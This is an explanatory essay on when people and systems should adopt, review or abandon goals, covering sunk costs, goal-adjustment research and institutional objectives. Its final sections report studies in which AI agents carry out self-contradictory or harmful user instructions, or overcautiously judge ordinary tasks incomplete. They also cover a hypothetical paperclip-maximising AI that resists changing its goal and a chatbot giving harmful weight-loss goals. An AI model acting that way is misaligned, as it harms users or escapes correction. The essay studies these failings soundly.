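Suppose a robot intends to fetch a particular cup from the kitchen, but someone has smashed it. A blindly committed robot would keep looking for it forever. A single-minded one would stop once it found the pieces. An open-minded one could also stop looking for an intact cup if it had given up the goal, perhaps because its owner no longer wanted coffee.

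Single-minded commitment is slightly weaker than Cohen and Levesque's rule. A robot that couldn't tell whether the cup was broken might stop believing that it could fetch the cup, yet not believe that it couldn't. A single-minded robot would then give up, while one that followed Cohen and Levesque's rule would keep looking.

Cohen and Levesque's rule would serve Ana badly, because it lets her give up a goal only if she has achieved it or believes it is impossible. If the stall does badly, her chance of success falls to 0.04 and going on is worth −21, but success is still possible, so the rule requires her to go on. She would also have to go on if the rent tripled, or if a friend suggested teaching adults and Ana realised she would much prefer it. She could give up for lack of ability only if she believed she would never acquire what she lacked.

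Cohen and Levesque also describe a relativised commitment, which an agent may drop when it believes some further condition no longer holds. Ana could make her commitment depend on the bakery still being the best use of her 40 units. That would take cost and alternatives into account, but she would have to run the other tests to know whether the condition held. Open-minded commitment has a similar gap, since it lets Ana stop once she no longer has the goal but doesn't specify what should make her give up the goal.

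In fairness, Cohen and Levesque were trying to describe commitment, and someone who dropped a goal whenever anything slightly better came along would hardly be committed to it.

*The Rationale behind the Concept of Goal* (Governatori, Olivieri and colleagues, 2015) proposes that an agent should rank its acceptable outcomes in advance. For example, Alice would most like to visit John on Saturday, then to visit her parents, then to watch a film at home. If she learns that John is away, or that a law forbids her to visit him, she plans to visit her parents. With a ranked list like this, Ana would know what to do if she lost the bakery, but she would move to the next option only if the current one became impossible or forbidden, not if it became too expensive.

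### How often to reconsider

Kinny and Georgeff (1991), in *Commitment and Effectiveness of Situated Agents*, used a simulation to study how committed an agent should be to its plans. A software agent moved around a grid and scored points by reaching holes, which appeared and disappeared. A "bold" agent carried out its whole plan before reconsidering, while a "cautious" one reconsidered at every opportunity. Planning took time, and the grid kept changing meanwhile.

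When the world changed slowly, bold agents did better, because cautious ones wasted time rethinking plans that were still good. When it changed quickly, cautious agents could do better, because they noticed sooner that a hole had disappeared or that a better one had appeared. The result also depended on how long planning took, since there would be no reason to be bold if reconsidering took no time.

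A grid is much simpler than a career, but Ana faces the same trade-off. Suppose that each review of her plans costs her *k*, that she spends *w* a month on the bakery, and that each month there is a small probability *λ* that the goal becomes hopeless without her noticing. If she reviews it every *T* months, the reviews cost her *k* / *T* a month. The bad news arrives, on average, halfway between two reviews, so she wastes about *wT* / 2 before she finds out. Her average monthly loss is therefore roughly:

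k / T + λwT / 2

This is smallest when:

T = √(2k / λw)

Suppose a review costs 0.04 and she spends 1 a month. If the monthly risk is 0.02, she should review the goal every two months. If the risk is 0.08, she should review it every month. So when the risk is four times as high, she should review the goal twice as often.

Between reviews, she can also watch for signs that are easy to check. Cariani proposes that an agent should reconsider whenever a conflicting option is valuable enough in some respect that the agent can assess with almost no effort. If Ana sees a job advertised at twice her salary, she can compare the pay at a glance and then decide whether to read further. The check will sometimes mislead her, since the hours may be terrible. But Cariani points out that an easy check that was always right would make deliberation unnecessary.

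### Costs already spent

Suppose that Ana has opened the shop and spent 20 of her 30. The usual advice is to ignore money that she can't get back, which economists call a sunk cost. If S is what she has already spent, R is what it would cost to finish, p is her chance of success and V is the value of success, her options are worth:

- Going on: pV − R − S
- Stopping: −S

Going on is worth pV − R more than stopping, whatever S is. If her chance is still 0.25, that is 25 − 10 = 15, even though the whole project was a slightly bad bet when she began. If a supermarket with its own bakery opens opposite and her chance falls to 0.05, it is 5 − 10 = −5, so she should stop. She will have lost 20, but she could expect to lose 25 if she went on.

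Money she can recover is different. If she could sell the oven for 4, continuing would mean giving up that 4, so it would be worth −9.

Robert Nozick accepted this argument in *The Nature of Rationality* as a rule for making money, but not as a general rule for decisions. He pointed out that we don't disregard our past commitments to other people, or the effort we have put into projects that help to define our lives. He also thought that a tendency to honour sunk costs could be useful. For example, he might know that he would enjoy going to plays over the winter, but would be reluctant to leave the house when the evening came. If he bought the tickets early, his dislike of wasting them could get him to the theatre.

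This is a good defence of buying the tickets because he expects his later reluctance to be a mistake. If he falls ill, or learns that the play is dreadful, he has a new reason to stay at home, and the price of the ticket doesn't weaken it. Ana could likewise pay for her whole business course in advance so that she doesn't quit on a dark evening in February, but the payment would be no reason to ignore the supermarket.

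Nozick's point about projects that define our lives is easier to include in the calculation. If Ana would put a value of 3 on finishing what she started, going on after the supermarket opens is worth −2 instead of −5, or −6 if she could sell the oven. Stopping is still better. She should count this value only if she really cares about finishing, not as a way to get her 20 back.

CUHK Business School's *Why do we like to cling to failing plans* reports another defence of persistence, by Jessica Kwong and Wong Kin-fai. They argue that people may put more into a failing plan as part of a strategy for carrying out a series of plans, which has to allow for some failures. That seems right about people who would otherwise quit at the first obstacle, but a strategy that works well overall can still be wrong in a particular case.

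### Inventors who carried on

Åstebro and colleagues (2007), in *Inventor Perseverance after Being Told to Quit*, studied independent inventors whose advisers had told them to stop working on a project. They describe the advice as a very good guide to whether an invention would succeed. Even so, 29 per cent of the inventors kept spending money on their projects and 51 per cent kept spending time on them.

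Optimists spent 166 per cent more after the advice than pessimists did. If a pessimist spent $3,000, an optimist would have spent about $8,000. Inventors who had spent more before the advice also spent more after it. Someone who had spent $10,000 before the advice typically spent another $10,000. Overconfidence in their own judgement made no difference, although the inventors were more overconfident than the general population.

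Åstebro and colleagues connect the past spending with sunk-cost bias, but there are other possible explanations. A medical device costs more to develop than a bottle opener both before and after the inventor gets advice, and a rich inventor can afford to spend more at both stages. The figures for time are also less worrying than they look, because some people enjoy inventing and would do it without any prospect of profit.

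*Why Do Inventors Continue When Experts Say Stop?* (Adomdza, 2004) found that inventors who had spent more time on an invention were more likely to discount expert advice to stop. An illusion of control, in which people overestimate their influence over the outcome, also played a part. That time may teach inventors things the expert doesn't know, so discounting the advice isn't always a bias. But inventors who think they know better should be able to say what the expert missed.

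Ana can protect herself by deciding in advance what evidence would make her stop, while she has little to lose by stopping. If she is already partway through the project, she can ask whether she would take it on today if it had the same chance of success and she faced only the cost of finishing it.

### Does giving up do people good?

The psychologist Carsten Wrosch and his colleagues study how people respond when they can't reach a goal. *The interpersonal benefits of goal adjustment capacities* explains that they distinguish the tendency to disengage (withdraw effort and commitment) from the tendency to re-engage (find and pursue other goals). A person may be good at one and bad at the other.

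Riddell, Sedikides and colleagues (2025), in *A meta-analytic review and conceptual model of the antecedents and outcomes*, combined 1,421 results from 235 studies of how people adjust their goals. They also looked at flexibility, a general willingness to adapt one's goals to circumstances. The main correlations were:

| Tendency | Well-being | Distress | Progress towards goals |
|---|---|---|---|
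| Disengagement | −0.03 (not significant) | −0.12 | −0.13 |
| Re-engagement | 0.26 | −0.21 | 0.10 (not significant) |
| Flexibility | 0.33 | −0.27 | 0.16 |

People who let go of goals more easily reported slightly less distress, including less stress, anxiety and depression, but not greater well-being. Ease of letting go accounts for only about 1.4 per cent of the variation in distress between people. Re-engagement is more strongly linked to well-being, but accounts for less than 7 per cent of the variation in it. An earlier meta-analysis of 7,241 people also found that well-being correlated less with disengagement (0.08) than with re-engagement (0.19).

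These figures suggest that a critic who persuades Ana to give up the bakery should also help her find something else to do. *Letting go or giving up?* cites research in which only people who gave up unattainable goals without taking up new ones reported feeling lonely and empty.

But correlations don't show that adjusting a goal makes anyone happier. Someone who isn't depressed may find it easier to start something new. Optimism may also explain part of the link, since optimists were much more likely to re-engage (a correlation of 0.41) and may be happier anyway. About 36 per cent of the studies followed people over time or ran experiments, and their results were similar. That makes it less likely that the link exists only because mood affects goals, but following people over time doesn't remove the effect of a stable trait such as optimism.

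The results also varied widely between studies, and Riddell and colleagues found signs that researchers had left some results unpublished. They rate the overall evidence as low to moderate in quality. *Individual differences in goal adjustment* even found that people who disengaged more easily had lower self-esteem and less positive emotion, although it measured everything at one time.

Most of the results on disengagement and re-engagement also come from a questionnaire about how people generally respond when they have to give up a goal, which is weak evidence about whether Ana should give up this one. Riddell told Curtin University that researchers still need to find out when people should stick with a goal and when they should change course.

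Keeping a dropped goal as a wish may have a drawback. Riddell and colleagues report that several theorists think people do worse if they stop pursuing a goal but remain attached to it, or keep pursuing it after they stop caring. Ana makes no mistake if she still wishes for a bakery, but if she thinks about it every day, she may find it harder to enjoy the degree.

### The tests in order: a Channel swim

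Maya, an accountant who swims well in pools, wants to swim the English Channel alone next summer. On her own scale, success is worth 100 and the attempt would cost 40, with 10 for a winter of training in cold water and 30 for the boat and everything else. She can go through the tests as follows.

1. Is the goal clear? Maya knows what would count as success and when she wants to achieve it, so she doesn't need to restate anything.
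2. Is it possible? People have swum the Channel since 1875, but no boat pilot has a free place next summer. She postpones the swim by a year and books a place.
3. Is success likely enough? She needs a chance of at least 40 / 100 = 0.40 and thinks she has 0.35, so committing herself fully is worth −5. She decides to gather evidence by ending her winter training with a six-hour swim in the sea. She thinks she has an even chance of finishing it. If she does, her chance of crossing the Channel rises to 0.65, and if she doesn't, it falls to 0.05. Stopping after a failure makes the plan worth −10 + 0.5 × (65 − 30) = 7.5.
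4. Does she have the ability? She is strong enough but has never spent more than an hour in cold water. Her first goals for the winter are therefore to get used to the cold and to learn how to pace herself and eat while swimming.
5. Does it cost too much? She compares the plan with the other things she already wants to do with the same time and money. None of them is worth more than 7.5 to her, so she keeps it.
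6. Has she overlooked anything? A friend mentions relay teams, whose members take turns to swim. Maya values a relay crossing at 50, gives it a 0.8 chance of success and would need to spend only 10 after the winter training. The relay by itself is worth 0.8 × 50 − 20 = 20, which is better than her plan to swim alone. But she can do better still by training first, then swimming alone if she finishes the six-hour swim and joining a relay if she doesn't. That is worth −10 + 0.5 × (65 − 30) + 0.5 × (40 − 10) = 22.5.
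7. Does anything outweigh the reasons for changing the goal? Maya has promised to raise money for a hospice by swimming the Channel. She asks the staff, who are happy with either kind of crossing, so she is free to change her plan.
8. When should she think again? She writes down that if she doesn't finish the six-hour swim she will join a relay, however much she has spent on preparing to swim alone. Until then she will reconsider only if she is injured or the pilot cancels, and a cold morning in January won't count.

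## Can the system that sets the goals be judged by the same tests?

Maya found her best plan only because a friend happened to mention relay teams. If she wants to depend less on luck next time, she has to look at how she forms her goals. A goal-setting system is whatever produces, selects and revises goals. It may be a person's desires and habits, an institution's procedure or a computer program.

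A critic can judge a system that sets goals by counting how many of the goals it adopts are faulty, or by checking whether it responds to evidence about possibility, ability, cost and alternatives. The count is a poor guide on its own, although it looks more objective.

### Counting faulty goals

Suppose that of 100 goals someone might adopt, 40 are sound, meaning that they pass all five tests, and 60 are faulty. A strict system and a lax one choose from the same list:

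| | Strict system | Lax system |
|---|---|---|
| Goals adopted | 12 | 60 |
| Sound goals among them | 11 | 36 |
| Faulty goals among them | 1 | 24 |
| Share that are faulty | 8% | 40% |
| Sound goals missed | 29 | 4 |

If a sound goal brings 10 and a faulty one loses 5, the strict system gains 11 × 10 − 1 × 5 = 105. The lax system gains 36 × 10 − 24 × 5 = 240, although two in five of its goals are faulty. If a faulty goal loses 15, the strict system gains 95 and the lax one gains nothing. They do equally well when a faulty goal loses about 10.9. Someone who never adopted a goal would have no faulty ones but would gain nothing. The share of faulty goals alone therefore doesn't show which system is better.

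The share of adopted goals that are faulty also depends on the ones available. The lax system adopts 90 per cent of the sound goals it considers and 40 per cent of the faulty ones. If 90 of the 100 candidates had been sound, it would have adopted 81 sound goals and 4 faulty ones. Under 5 per cent of its goals would then have been faulty, compared with the strict system's 8 per cent, even though its judgement had not improved. People from families with money and good advice may look wise because they have better goals to choose from.

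Psychologists who study how people detect faint signals separate how well someone tells a signal from noise and how much evidence she needs before she says yes. A common measure of how well she tells them apart, applied to goals, is:

d′ = z(share of sound goals adopted) − z(share of faulty goals adopted)

Here z converts a share into a position on the bell curve, in standard deviations from the middle. The strict system adopts 27.5 per cent of the sound goals and 1.7 per cent of the faulty ones, which gives a d′ of about 1.53. The lax system's d′ is also about 1.53, so by this measure the two are equally good at telling sound goals from faulty ones and differ only in how much evidence they require to adopt a goal.

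How likely a goal must be to be sound before someone adopts it depends on the stakes. If a sound goal brings 10 and a faulty one loses L, a goal is worth adopting when the chance that it is sound exceeds L / (10 + L). The threshold is one in three when L is 5 and three in five when L is 15. A student with a free summer can reasonably adopt goals that a parent with a mortgage should turn down, because the student has less to lose.

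### Looking at how the system responds

Suppose Ben adopts whatever goals his older sister adopts. She is sensible, so most of his goals turn out to be sound. Then she takes up climbing, and so does he, although he is terrified of heights. Even when his goals were sound, they had never depended on any evidence about himself.

A critic can test this by changing one piece of evidence and seeing whether the goal changes. For example, the critic can check whether Ana stops planning a bakery if the council stops issuing licences, whether she redoes her sums if the rent doubles, and whether she at least considers teaching adults if a friend suggests it.

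A responsive system can still produce a faulty goal when the evidence is misleading. The woman who mixed petrol with tonic had good reason to think the bottle contained gin, so nothing was wrong with how she formed her goal. Responding also takes time, as the grid simulations of bold and cautious agents showed, so a good system doesn't respond to everything.

The record still counts as evidence, because critics can rarely run the experiment. But most people adopt few large goals, and a short record is weak evidence. If a quarter of the goals a system adopted were faulty in the long run, about one in six batches of 12 goals would still contain at most one faulty goal.

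### Aspiration levels

Satisficing includes a simple goal-setting system, the rule a person uses to raise or lower her standard for what is good enough. Herbert Simon called that standard her aspiration level.

One version of the rule moves the level halfway towards the latest result:

new level = old level + ½ × (latest result − old level)

Suppose Ana aims to sell 100 loaves a week at her stall but sells 60 every week. Her target falls to 80, then 70, 65 and 62.5, and after six weeks it is within one loaf of what she sells. The rule has adjusted her goal to her ability without her having to work out what that ability is, which makes it useful to busy people.

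But the target would fall in the same way if the cause were temporary, such as six weeks of rain, or easy for her to change, such as her price. The target also doesn't depend on what she needs. If she must sell 90 loaves a week to pay the rent on a shop, she will end up content with sales that would ruin her. This is close to the fox's mistake about the grapes. An observer who counted how often she met her target would think she was improving. She can protect herself by keeping the target at 90 or above, even after a run of bad weeks.

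The same kind of rule produces failures when results are good. A climber who moves up a grade after every success and down after every failure will fail on about half her climbs, however good she becomes. Her failures show only that she keeps choosing climbs near the limit of her ability, which is probably where she learns most.

### Emotions as setters of goals

Many goals come from feelings, without any calculation. Simon argued in 1967 that emotions interrupt what a person is doing when something more urgent comes up. The psychologists Keith Oatley and Philip Johnson-Laird developed a similar view in 1987, that emotions change a person's priorities when her plans become more or less likely to succeed. Anger follows an obstacle and makes her try harder, while sadness follows the loss of a major plan and leads her to look for a new one.

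If this view is right, emotions serve some of the same purpose as the tests. They respond to evidence about whether a goal is still attainable, and do so faster than anyone could estimate a probability.

Fear shows again why counting faults is misleading. Suppose running away from a noise in the bushes does 1 unit of harm and staying when there is a predator does 100. Running is then worthwhile whenever the chance of a predator is above 1 per cent, so a well-adjusted fear could send someone running dozens of times for every real danger. The psychiatrist Randolph Nesse calls this the smoke detector principle, because people put up with an alarm that goes off when they burn toast so that it will also go off in a fire.

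Emotions respond less well to evidence when it comes as an argument. Hume thought that a passion yields as soon as a person sees her mistake, but the traveller who buys a ticket and can't board the plane may already know that flying is safe. Repeating the accident statistics probably won't help her. Gradual practice often does help people with such fears, so her fear does respond to evidence, though more to experience than to figures. A critic who wants to change her goals should take that into account.

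### Choosing ends in order to have ends

A person's desires and habits also produce final ends. Since a final end serves no further goal, it is hard to see how anyone could use instrumental reasoning to assess the choice of one.

Schmidtz, in *Choosing Ends*, thinks the system that sets the goals can be judged by the same tests. In his example, a teenager named Kate has no idea what she wants to do with her life but badly wants to do something. She settles on becoming a surgeon, and in time she pursues surgery for its own sake. Schmidtz calls her earlier goal of settling on a career a "maieutic" end, after the Greek word for midwifery. A person achieves such an end by acquiring other ends.

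Schmidtz argues that surgery can be more than a means for Kate even though she chose it in order to have a career, because her reasons for choosing an end can differ from her reasons for pursuing it later. He may have nurtured his love of writing partly because it would help him get a university job, but it would be odd to infer that he will have no wish to write once he retires. Kate still has a reason to operate when she stops looking for a career, because by then she has one. She would lose that reason if she had wanted surgery only for the prestige and then stopped caring about prestige.

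This seems right, so a critic can apply the tests of cost and alternatives to the adoption of a final end. He can ask whether coming to care about surgery served what Kate wanted at the time, and whether coming to care about something else would have served it better.

Almost any career would have given the teenage Kate what she wanted, so her wish to settle on something gives her no reason to prefer surgery to accountancy. Schmidtz responds by appealing to ends that people simply find themselves with, such as surviving and being good at what they do. These are stable enough to serve as a standard for the ends people choose. If Kate is clumsy and hates hospitals, surgery will frustrate her wish to be competent, and she has a reason to choose again. But the sadistic dentist is competent too, so this standard won't satisfy anyone who thinks his end is the problem.

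### Goals that come in sets

Institutions usually adopt goals in groups. In the late 1990s the Swedish parliament adopted a system of environmental objectives describing the state of the environment it wanted to reach within a generation. Edvardsson (2006), in *Rational Environmental Goals And Sustainable Planning*, examined whether three of these objectives were each precise, evaluable, approachable and motivating, and whether together they formed a coherent set. She found problems with the system, and thought some of them would affect any attempt to manage the environment by setting goals.

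Writing later as Edvardsson Björnberg, she explained coherence mainly in terms of support and conflict. One goal supports another if achieving it makes the other easier to achieve, and conflicts with it if pursuing it makes the other harder to achieve. A single decision can help one goal and hinder another. For example, closing a nuclear power plant might help a country become ecologically sustainable but also raise unemployment.

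Some of Sweden's environmental objectives conflict with each other. Hydropower serves the objective of limiting climate change, but its dams damage the rivers that another objective is meant to protect. An official who examined each objective separately could approve both. Sweden had 16 objectives by 2005, so checking them all for conflict meant comparing 120 pairs. The number of pairs may explain why institutions often discover conflicts between their goals late.

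Edvardsson Björnberg points out that coherence usually matters more among the goals an agent considers most important. An agent may lose less by tolerating a conflict between two minor goals than by resolving it.

Institutions also turn broad goals into narrower ones, which may fail to serve the broad ones. In one of her examples, a police department wants to solve more violent crimes. It adopts the sub-goal of raising the percentage of sex crimes it solves, and then another of removing from its list any sex crime it hasn't solved within three weeks. Each step gives officers clearer instructions. But the last step raises the percentage without solving any crimes, so a critic who judged the department by how many of its goals it met would wrongly praise it for removing unsolved crimes from the list.

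A sub-goal can also be harmless but useless. Someone who wants to bathe in a Scottish stream learns nothing from the sub-goal of getting to one. Edvardsson Björnberg therefore requires sub-goals to be useful and relevant. They should tell people something new about what to do, and achieving them should bring the main goal closer.

The people who set public goals are often not the people who carry them out. An inspector may know within months that an objective is unattainable in her district, but she can't change it, and the ministers who could may not hear from her. An institution can therefore fail to respond to evidence even when it is full of people who respond sensibly. To judge the institution, a critic has to check whether evidence against a goal reaches anyone with the power to act on it.

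### Artificial goal-setters

Some computer programs choose which goals to practise. In *MAGELLAN*, Gaven, Carta and colleagues (2025) trained a small language model in a simulated world of objects, plants and animals. Of its 25,000 possible goals, 80 per cent were impossible, such as growing a lion in a scene without water. The program estimated its chance of success at each goal, compared this with its earlier estimate, and favoured the goals where the difference was largest. Impossible goals and goals the program has already mastered both score zero.

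Looking for progress also helps to distinguish ability from luck. *Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2020), a survey of such programs, notes that an agent, like Kenny's darts player, may sometimes reach a goal by chance without being able to improve at it.

This was the only method that reached a success rate of 90 per cent in every category of possible goal without relying on experts to sort the goals. Yet even late in training it chose about one goal in five at random, so at least 16 per cent of its practice goals were impossible. It needed the random choices to discover new goals it could learn, though they also led to those wasted attempts. The program responded to evidence about possibility and ability, but it had no way to assess whether growing lions was worthwhile. Its designers had already decided that it should succeed at as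 many goals as possible.

Other agents receive their goals from a user and must decide whether to go ahead. In *Just Do It!?*, Shayegani, Hines and colleagues (2025) tested nine language models on 90 computer tasks that an agent shouldn't simply carry out. Thirty had contradictory or infeasible goals, such as protecting confidential files by giving everyone full access to them. The models set out to do what they were told in 81 per cent of all the tasks and 87 per cent of those thirty. The researchers had refined the tasks until they reliably produced this behaviour, so these figures don't estimate how often it happens in everyday use. Every task also had something wrong with it, so an agent that refused everything would have scored perfectly.

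*Do GUI Agents Know When Not to Act?* (Huang, Ju and colleagues, 2026) avoided that problem by including feasible instructions. GPT-5 handled 76 per cent of these correctly, but it correctly stopped for only 4 per cent of the instructions that contradicted themselves and 1 per cent of those that didn't fit what was on the screen. When it was told to check feasibility first, those last two figures rose to 51 and 48 per cent, with no loss on the feasible instructions. So it could detect many of the conflicts but didn't usually check for them. Some agents mentioned the conflict and then acted anyway.

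Agents that are told to check whether a task is feasible can still attempt impossible ones. Cheng, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?*, made 1,036 tasks infeasible by removing tools that the agents needed. Although the instructions asked for a judgement of feasibility, the nine models wrongly carried on in 23.5 to 73.9 per cent of cases. *WindowsWorld* (2026) reports the opposite failing in an agent called UIPath, which was too ready to judge tasks incomplete. This helped it score well on infeasible tasks, but it did badly on ordinary ones.

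### Could a clever agent question its final goal?

The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that almost any level of intelligence could go with almost any final goal, so a brilliant machine might care only about making paperclips. Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, object that this is true only of intelligence in the narrow sense of finding means to a given goal. They argue that a machine dangerous enough to escape human control would need a broader intelligence. If a Go-playing machine can work out that it can't win once someone turns it off, they see no reason why it couldn't also realise that some things matter more than winning at Go.

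Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, agrees that the machine could consider whether to change its goal, but argues that its only standard for deciding would be the goal it already has. A paperclip maker considering whether to protect ecosystems instead would judge which goal leads to more paperclips, and would nearly always keep its present one. It might switch if a stronger machine promised it a mountain of paperclips for doing so and threatened to destroy it for refusing.

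Häggström allows one large exception, which is that the machine might change its goal if objective moral truths exist, any sufficiently intelligent agent can discover them, and knowing them compels the agent to act on them. He doubts all this but admits that his argument assumes from the start that such an agent can have a stable final goal.

Häggström has the stronger argument, because being able to ask a question doesn't supply an answer. But he goes too far when he suggests that people change their goals more easily because they are confused about what they want. Ana can question the bakery because she also wants a degree, a sound roof and evenings with her father. Müller and Cannon's argument works for an agent like her, but not for an agent with only one final goal, which has nothing to weigh that goal against.

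### Whose end is the standard?

This difficulty affects every goal-setting system. Without asking what anyone wants, a critic can usually find out whether a goal is possible, how likely it is to be achieved and whether the agent has the ability to achieve it. But he can judge cost and alternatives only relative to some end, and several people may have a claim to choose that end.

Suppose a fitness program sets a weekly goal for its user, and her gains and the company's are as follows:

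| Goal | Chance that she completes it | Average value to her | Average income for the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walk for ten minutes a day | 0.95 | 4 | 3 |
| Train for a 10-kilometre run | 0.50 | 9 | 2 |
| Post her results every day | 0.80 | 1 | 6 |

If the program selects goals by how likely they are to be completed, it will choose the walk. The run would be best for the user and the posts best for the company. Choosing the walk is therefore sound by the standard of completion but faulty by the other two.

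The program's own end is the weakest candidate. Completion is its end only in the sense that an engineer told it to maximise completion, and the program would lose nothing if she changed the instruction. An end is more plausibly an agent's own if the agent would resist having it changed, as Häggström's paperclip maker would. Even then, the agent's end gives the people it advises no reason to pursue that end.

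The designer's end explains why the program works as it does, and the company can use it to decide when the program needs repair. But the user will have to do the running or posting, so her ends should decide whether a goal is worth the burden it puts on her. *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (Molinaro, August and colleagues, 2026) mentions a chatbot called Tessa, which suggested weight-loss goals to people with eating disorders until the National Eating Disorders Association suspended it. Those goals may well have been attainable, but they were faulty because pursuing them could harm the people who received them.

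A user's ends are also distinct from her instructions. If she asks an agent to protect her files by giving everyone access to them, her end is to protect the files. Shayegani and colleagues found agents justifying such actions by saying that the user had asked for them, but the best reason not to follow her instruction is that doing so would defeat her own end.

People also have something like designers. Owen Wingrave's family raised him to be a soldier, but the upbringing left him hating military life. It was a failure by his family's standard, but it did no harm by the standard of Owen himself, who would have to do the fighting.
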